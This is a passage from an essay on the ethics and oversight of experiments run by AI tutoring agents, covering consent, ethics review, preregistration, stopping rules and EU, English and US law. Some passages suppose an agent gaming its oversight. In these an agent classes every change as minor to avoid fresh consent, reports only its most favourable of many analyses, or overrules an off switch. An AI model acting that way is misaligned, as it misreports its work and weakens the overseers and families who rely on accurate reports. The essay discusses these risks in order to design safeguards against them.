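To see how common this reaction is, the researchers ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about someone who introduced policy A, introduced policy B or ran a randomized experiment to compare them. Participants then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. The average rating was 3.93 for printing it on badges, 4.35 for putting it on posters and 2.74 for running an experiment to compare the two. Healthcare workers reacted similarly.

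None of the scenarios concerned students' learning, though one was about teachers' well-being, which was the closest. For four of the scenarios, the table shows the share of participants who called each decision inappropriate.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Teacher well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% |
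| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

In the four studies where the researchers classified people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy did so, although nobody in those stories had been asked either. Meyer and colleagues find this inconsistent. But the inconsistency does not show that consent is unnecessary, because one could resolve it either by dropping the demand for consent to experiments or by asking people before introducing any untested policy.

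Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that many participants disliked one of the policies rather than the experiment itself. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that gives some people dairy and others peanuts. The figures for retirement plans fit this explanation. If different people disliked each plan, 38.8% would object to at least one, slightly more than the 36.8% who objected to the experiment. When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 and people's less preferred policy scored 3.44. They estimated the second figure by pairing different participants, because nobody in the original studies had rated both policies.

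Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, avoided this problem by asking 1,955 people to rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than each person's less preferred policy. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, so some people do have this reaction, but 37% ranked the experiment as the best option.

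Later studies suggest that the aversion depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who found the aversion only when they repeated an original study exactly. It disappeared when they changed the wording, the response options or the mix of countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the longer descriptions in those studies may have made participants less attentive, which would also hide a real aversion.

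People may also disapprove of an experiment and choose it anyway. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025), only 39% of participants rated an experiment as the most morally appropriate way to run a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When other participants made a choice that could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. These participants could also earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data. In a representative German survey by Fischer, Grewenig and colleagues, 75% supported testing policies on a small scale first, whether or not the question used the word "experiment".

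These results weaken the claim that the public will not tolerate experiments in schools. They are less informative about consent, because participants were judging or choosing experiments on other people. Someone may want a school to test its tutor and still want to know when their own child is in the test.

### Choice when nothing is at risk

Another reason to ask learners, which does not depend on harm, is that consent gives people a say in whether others use them to gather evidence. Meyer and colleagues accept that a person may reasonably decline a medical trial because they care about the side effects, even if experts think the treatments equally effective. Similarly, two kinds of help may teach equally well, but one student may dislike being questioned and another may dislike reading worked solutions.

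Random assignment can also seem unfair in itself. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials that gave money to some poor households but not to others that were just as poor, and some of those left out were resentful. Getting a different hint matters far less than missing out on money, and a student who is randomly assigned again for every question is unlikely to feel left out. A student who spends a whole term with a tutor that refuses to give answers, while a friend's tutor explains everything, has more reason to complain.

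Reich replies that schooling already involves compulsion, and that compelling a few students for everyone's benefit has a long history. Since 1969, the National Assessment of Educational Progress has tested a small sample of American students each year, and the results have shaped education policy. This comparison works best when the public benefits. A company that keeps its findings secret is having students contribute to its product, which is harder to justify without their agreement.

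The respect-for-choice argument is strong enough to require notice, but not individual consent for every ordinary hint. Students have never had a veto over how a teacher words an explanation, and it would be strange to give them one only when the wording is being tested. Being told about a test does not burden them. *Speeding Time to Discovery with Digital Learning Platforms*, from the classroom-experiment platform Terracotta, holds that students should know when an instructor is trying something new. It adds that there is little evidence in education that students' awareness of being in a study changes their behaviour in ways that cause problems. A notice can also be general. Pearson could have told students that it was comparing kinds of feedback without revealing which messages it hoped would motivate them.

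### Forms of consent for a tutor that keeps changing

Asking before every choice is impractical. A CK-12 biology student would have faced about 25 requests, which would have interrupted the lessons more than the experiment did. An agent may also try actions that nobody had thought of when the student signed up. Consent therefore has to cover a range of actions.

| Form | What people decide | Main weakness |
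|---|---|---|
| Consent to a bounded range | Whether the tutor may try certain kinds of action for a set time | The range may be too vague to mean anything |
| Renewed consent | Whether the tutor may go beyond that range | People stop reading frequent requests |
| Notice with a non-experimental alternative | Whether to leave the experiment | Silence may mean that nobody read the notice |
| Decision by the school | Whether its students take part | A family that objects may have no say |

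A bounded range should be specific enough for a parent to picture the worst likely outcome. A parent learns almost nothing from "The tutor may personalise learning." A better description would be, "Until December, the tutor will choose between hints that a teacher has read. It will not experiment on graded work or in the two weeks before an exam." Porcaro told Tamez-Robledo that users accept tests on supplementary material much more readily than on graded work.

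The developer should ask for consent again when the tutor starts writing its own hints, uses a new kind of personal data or pursues a different reward. Replacing the language model should also require new consent, because it may change every sentence the student reads even if the permitted actions stay the same. Software can check an action against a list, but it should not decide alone whether a change is important enough to require consent, because an agent rewarded for improving its teaching would gain from classing every change as minor.

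Students who decline the experiment still need a decent lesson. If they stay on a poor version for years while everyone else's tutor improves, refusing puts them at a disadvantage and the choice is not very free. The developer can reduce that disadvantage by adding hints to their version once the experiment has shown that hints work. The developer should randomly assign students only after families have chosen whether to take part, so that the experiment compares similar students, though its results may not apply to those who declined.

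The tutor should also stop using a student's answers once the student leaves the experiment. Removing earlier answers is easy with simple Thompson sampling, because the developer can subtract that student's successes and failures from the counts. It is much harder with a language model trained on the student's conversations, and families should know this before they agree.

Schools can decide for learners where they already do so, such as in choosing which reviewed exercises to use. They can also question a company about its evidence better than most parents can. Jeff Dieffenbach of MIT told Tamez-Robledo that parents always give informed consent in the school studies there. Parents dislike having their child in a control group, so researchers there may offer that group something else of value, such as mathematics lessons during a trial of a reading programme. A tutoring company could likewise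 offer something of value to schools that agree to wait for a new feature.

The Taipei trial combined several of these forms. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* reports that the team briefed teachers in person about the study and the platform, and the teachers then recruited students. All participants gave informed consent but did not know the details of the random assignment, and a university ethics board had approved the study. The algorithm chose only the difficulty of reviewed problems, so the team could state in advance what it might do. The chatbot's replies were harder to describe because nobody could read them beforehand.

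Students chose whether to sign up for the course, but everyone who signed up entered the trial. Those who wanted the certificate, which counted toward university applications, could not take the course outside the trial. Most participants were in tenth grade, and the description of the consent procedure does not mention parents.

In the earlier pilot, the team switched the groups after the midterm exam so that students would see the arrangement as fair. Lynch recommends such a switch because every student gets both versions. But what students learn under one version affects how they do under the next, so the researchers could use only the results from before the switch to compare the groups. A switch also cannot make up for a harmful version, because the second group then gets it too.

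## Who watches the experiment and can stop it

Families can agree to a limited range of experiments, but someone has to check that the tutor stays within it and stop the tutor if it doesn't. Education research has established ways of doing this, though nearly all of them assume a human researcher who plans one study, runs it for a fixed time and reports the results. An autonomous tutoring agent may instead change its hints every day and keep experimenting indefinitely.

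### Approving a study and its changes

Before a study starts, the researcher gives the ethics board a protocol, a written plan of who will take part, what will happen to them and what the researcher will measure. The board can reject the plan, ask for changes or later suspend its approval. This oversight relies on a researcher who can describe the experiment in advance and take responsibility for it. A developer can name a person to take responsibility for an agent, but nobody can tell the board beforehand which hints the agent will write.

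Under the US Common Rule, a researcher also needs the board's approval before changing an approved study, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to participants. An agent that changed its hints on each of 180 school days would need 180 approvals a year, and a board can take weeks to grant one.

If the board has approved Thompson sampling between two hints, the odds of showing each hint can shift every hour without a change to the protocol, because the protocol already contains the rule that shifts them. Adding a third hint does change the protocol. For an agent that writes its own hints, the board could approve limits instead: the topics, the kinds of help, the reward, the dates and the largest share of students who may see anything new. The agent could act freely within those limits, and only a person could ask the board to widen them. The exception for hazards also suits software,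 provided that it lets the agent withdraw any hint at once but not add one from outside the limits.

Approving limits on hints is a weaker safeguard than approving the hints themselves, because the board can't read hints that don't exist yet. The board could ask teachers to read 100 hints that the agent has written for past questions. But even if none of them had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent writing ten hints a day would make a serious error every three or four days.

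Many tutoring experiments never go before an ethics review board, because they are exempt as normal educational practice or because a company is testing its own product.

### An AI system that ran three psychology studies

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, August 2025) describes an AI system that conceived, ran and wrote up three psychology studies. More than 50 agents, built on publicly available language models, divided up the work. The studies concerned visual memory, mental rotation of shapes and the vividness of mental images. The system recruited 288 people online for the first study, and the other two analysed the same data. Each study took the system about 17 hours, excluding data collection, and cost about $114 in computing. Paying the participants cost about $4,500.

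| People decided or did | The system decided or did |
|---|---|
| Chose the available tasks and questionnaire | Chose the hypotheses |
| Obtained approval from an ethics board | Calculated how many participants each study needed |
| Checked the recruitment settings and launched the study | Wrote the recruitment settings |
| Watched participants' messages during data collection | Cleaned and analysed the data |
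| Picked the final versions of some figures | Interpreted the results and wrote the papers |

The system could have launched the study itself with a single command, but the team kept the launch manual so that a person would check the settings first. The system's own safeguards, which included limits on running time and storage, security checks on software packages and a log of its activity, mainly protected the computers. Participants were protected by people and by the choice of established tasks, and the system never saw participants' names.

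Ethics approval worked here because the system could not choose what happened to participants. The board could know every task in advance, even though it could not know every hypothesis. An agent that writes hints, by contrast, may keep the same research question all year while changing the treatment daily.

The studies also show the uses and limits of preregistration. To preregister a study, a researcher files a dated plan of the hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data, so that others can tell if the analysis changed to suit the results. This assumes the researcher will follow the plan or admit to departing from it. The system wrote a preregistration report for its research, but human reviewers found one criterion in the third paper confusing because it was 70% in the plan and 65% in the analysis. The system had also calculated that this study needed 566 participants, about twice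 as many as it had.

Preregistration matters more when software does the analysis, because trying another analysis costs little. In these studies, one full analysis cost about $53, so an agent could run twenty for about $1,050 and report only the most favourable. If the twenty were independent and there was no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. When Wehr and colleagues reran the third study five times, the analyses differed considerably but reached the same broad conclusions. That is reassuring, though nobody had rewarded the system for finding an effect.

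A developer can preregister the outcome, the comparison group, the test date and the size of loss that will end the experiment, even though the agent has yet to write the hints themselves. These terms don't have to change when the hints do. The developer should file the plan with an outside registry, where the agent cannot edit it.

### Keeping the judge separate from the tutor

In some large medical trials, an independent committee sees the results for each group while the trial is running, but the researchers do not. Researchers who saw them might continue a failing trial or stop early because of a chance run of good results. An adaptive tutor has to see some results during the experiment because it uses each one to choose the next hint. The developer can still withhold other evidence from the tutor, such as scores on a delayed test, and send it to a committee that has no stake in the product.

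A second language model is a poor substitute for that committee. Wehr and colleagues' system included agents that reviewed its work, and when the team removed them from the design, analysis or writing stage, one run in three failed completely. But those reviewers were part of the system they checked. A reviewer that checks a tutor's hints may also make the same mistakes as the tutor, especially if both use the same underlying model.

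Researchers must also tell the ethics board promptly about unexpected problems that put participants at risk. Medical researchers report adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. Researchers can only report problems that somebody notices. Wehr and colleagues had two experimenters watching messages, but a student using a tutor at home may be upset with no adult in the room.

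Software can help people notice problems. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), which sets out product safety standards for schools in England, says that an AI tutor should alert school staff when a student discloses something that may be a safeguarding concern, and should report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking for them. For an agent that experiments, the developer could add reports of false rules, of students who quit in distress and of experiments outside the agreed dates. The agent should forward every such report to a person and not decide which ones matter.

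When versions change quickly, few students see each one, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a hint is harmless. If 20 students see a hint and none complains, it could still upset about one student in seven. Complaints add up over a term, so a person should look for patterns by type of hint as well as by individual hint.

Researchers usually debrief participants, telling them what the study did, after it ends. An agent's experiment may never end, so the developer has to choose a date for debriefing, such as the end of each term. The agent's log can make debriefing easier by showing exactly which students saw which hint. If a hint taught a false rule, the school can find those students and correct the mistake, which a general notice about "improving our service" would not do.

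### A stopping rule for weekly checks

A stopping rule says in advance what result will end a trial. Suppose a tutor gives its usual hint to 100 students a week and a new hint to another 100, with different students each week, and a school compares the results so far every Friday for ten weeks. If both hints work 60% of the time, a single test at the end has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If the school tests every Friday and stops at the first significant result, the chance is 19%.

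Each Friday, the difference has another chance to cross the threshold by luck. A trial that stops there never collects the later data that might have brought the difference back down. Ten unrelated trials would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, but the chance here is lower because each Friday's results include the data from all earlier weeks.

A corrected threshold makes each check stricter, so that the chance of a false alarm across all ten weekly checks is 5%. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold every week. Here it stops the trial only if chance alone would produce so large a difference at most 1.06% of the time in a single test, instead of the usual 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is extremely strict at first and close to the usual 5% threshold by the last check.

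| | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap that stops the trial in week 1 | 14 points | 18 points | 46 points |
| Gap that stops it in week 5 | 6.1 points | 7.9 points | 9.1 points |
| Gap that stops it in week 10 | 4.3 points | 5.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Chance of a false alarm over ten weeks | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of stopping by week 3 if the new hint works only 45% of the time | 97% | 89% | just under 50% |

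Pocock's rule suits a tutor better when the purpose is to catch harm. Under the other rule, a new hint could stay in use after doing 40 points worse than the usual one in the first week. The school might accept more false alarms about harm than about benefit, since withdrawing a sound hint only returns students to the usual one. But on a large platform with 200 sound new hints on trial and no correction, about 19 would look significantly worse at some point and be withdrawn unnecessarily.

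The calculation assumes that the hint stays the same. If the agent rewrites it in week 4, the first three weeks of data come from a different hint. If it writes a new one every day, each hint reaches only 20 students, and a single check without correction would miss a gap of less than about 30 points. The agent could keep replacing bad hints with bad hints and never trigger the rule.

The school can avoid this by testing the agent instead of the hint. It keeps 100 students a week on the usual lesson and compares them with 100 taught by the agent, whatever the agent is trying that week. The thresholds in the table then apply to the agent as a whole. A single terrible hint can still go unnoticed in the average, so the school also needs the individual reports.

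An algorithm must not control how many students are in the comparison group, because these thresholds don't hold when the odds of assignment depend on earlier results. Li and colleagues tested a partial remedy, a cap on the odds that guarantees each version a minimum share of students. This preserves the comparison, but the odds still change within the cap. A fixed comparison group outside the algorithm is simpler to analyse. If staff watch a live dashboard instead of checking on Fridays, they need a stricter threshold that stays valid however often they look.

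### Oversight through a shared platform

Researchers often run experiments through a service that many courses share. Schmucker and colleagues describe three such services in their review of earlier work. E-TRIALS, part of the ASSISTments homework platform, lets researchers and educators compare problem sets and kinds of help. UpGrade, from Carnegie Learning, runs A/B tests and works with different learning platforms. EASI ("Experiment as a Service") runs adaptive experiments across platforms. Its trials on the Open Learning Initiative's course platform, with 2,295 students in all, tested ways to get students to take part in practice activities.

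The review covers what these services can test, but not who approves a study, what researchers see, or whether a teacher can turn an experiment off. A school needs those answers in writing. If the service accepts a university's ethics approval, the school should ask whether anyone also checks the company's own tests. Researchers usually need to know which version each student got and how the student did, but not the student's name. A teacher may be able to avoid an experiment by not assigning the work, but then the class misses the lesson too. A better option would be a switch that returns the class to the usual version and changes nothing else.

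A shared service is a good place for a switch that stops the experiment. If a separate program chooses which version the tutor shows, an administrator can set it to return the usual version to everyone. The agent cannot overrule this unless it also has access to the service. The service can also keep the log and hold the comparison group fixed across many schools, which helps detect losses too small to see in one class.

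An off switch works less well for a language-model tutor, because turning off the experiment would return students to the usual prompt rather than to text that a person has read. It works even less well if the tutor keeps notes on which explanations worked, unless the switch also clears those notes or makes the tutor ignore them.

### EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems by their purpose, so it can apply to a product experiment that nobody calls research. It places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate learning outcomes in schools, whether or not the results steer a student's learning, and those that assess what level of education a person should receive. A school's AI tutor that marks answers and uses the results to choose the next lesson seems to fit the first description.

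The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of the second. A tool that a school uses to place incoming students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes is high-risk, even if it only makes recommendations to teachers. A tool that suggests courses to students for their own use, based on interests and goals they enter, is not high-risk. The same algorithm could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on who uses it.

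Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, monitor the product after sale and let a person interrupt it. The original Act set the start date for these duties as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for education and the other listed uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

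Even then, the duties will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether an agent that rewrites its own hints has changed its design. A developer could release such an agent in November 2027 and argue that its design has not changed, since learning was part of it from the start.

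Under the Act, if a system that needs a formal assessment keeps learning after release, changes that the developer specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. This is similar to an ethics board approving limits instead of hints, and it raises the same problem of deciding how specific the limits must be.

The EU AI Act's *Article 60* also sets rules for testing high-risk systems on people before the systems go on sale. The developer must submit a testing plan to a national authority, register the test and finish within six months, with one possible extension of another six. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Any ethics review that other laws require still applies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*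 reproduces the rule that people must freely give informed consent before they take part.

These are the Act's closest equivalent to the rules for research, but they cover only testing before release. They don't apply to a company that sells a finished tutor and then compares hints on its customers. It is also uncertain whether they have legal force before December 2027, because the 2026 regulation postponed the classification that determines which systems are high-risk, though not Article 60 itself.

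### England's standards for schools

England's standards apply to generative AI products for schools and colleges, whether or not the supplier is doing research. They are guidance for suppliers and buyers, not law, although they refer to laws on data protection and equality. They have force mainly when schools refuse to buy products that don't meet them.

Several of the Department for Education's standards resemble research oversight. The department expects suppliers to test new versions sufficiently before release, have experts monitor the effects on children's development and provide a formal complaints process. Suppliers should also publish a child-development impact plan with design hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates, which is close to preregistration for a product. The standards do not specify whether a new hint written by an agent counts as a "new version". If it does, suppliers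 whose agents change hints every day would have to test them every day.

Under one standard that could stop many experiments, suppliers should not use students' own work to improve or develop a product without the copyright owner's permission. For a child, a parent or guardian must give that permission. An essay or a written explanation could easily count as the student's own work, but a tick in a multiple-choice box probably wouldn't. An agent may therefore need permission to learn from what children write, but not to count their right answers.

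The standards also limit which versions a supplier can try. A tutor should not give full solutions or complete worked examples by default, and should show a full solution only after a genuine attempt by the student. These rules would exclude the unrestricted chatbot that lowered exam scores in the Turkish trial. They might also exclude some useful teaching, since a policy that chose when to show worked examples seemed to help weaker students in the logic tutor.

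### US rules on student data

Federal privacy laws in the United States apply to product experiments as well as research, but they regulate how data is handled, not how students are taught. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act covers schools that receive federal education money and normally requires them to get a parent's consent before sharing a student's records. A school can share records without consent with a company that does work the school would otherwise do itself and stays under the school's direct control. Another exception covers studies done for schools to improve instruction, if there is a written agreement. A company that lawfully holds the records for tutoring does not need new consent under this law each time it compares two hints.

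A second law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, bars schools from requiring students to answer questions about psychological problems and other sensitive subjects without a parent's written consent, in programmes that the federal education department funds. A tutor that surveyed children about anxiety to choose their hints might need that consent, but one that inferred anxiety from their typing might not, even though it would hold similar information.

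The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to online services that collect personal information from children under 13. These services normally need a parent's consent, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has long allowed schools to consent instead when the company uses the data only for education. The commission revised its rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of it. They now need separate consent to pass children's data to others for purposes not integral to the service, and the commission counts training AI as such a purpose. A tutoring company that sends children's conversations to another firm to train a model therefore faces a stricter rule than one that runs a bandit algorithm on its own records.

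The commission can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever a company calls its experiments. If a company promises schools that teachers have read every hint and then lets an agent write new ones, the commission could base a case on that promise.
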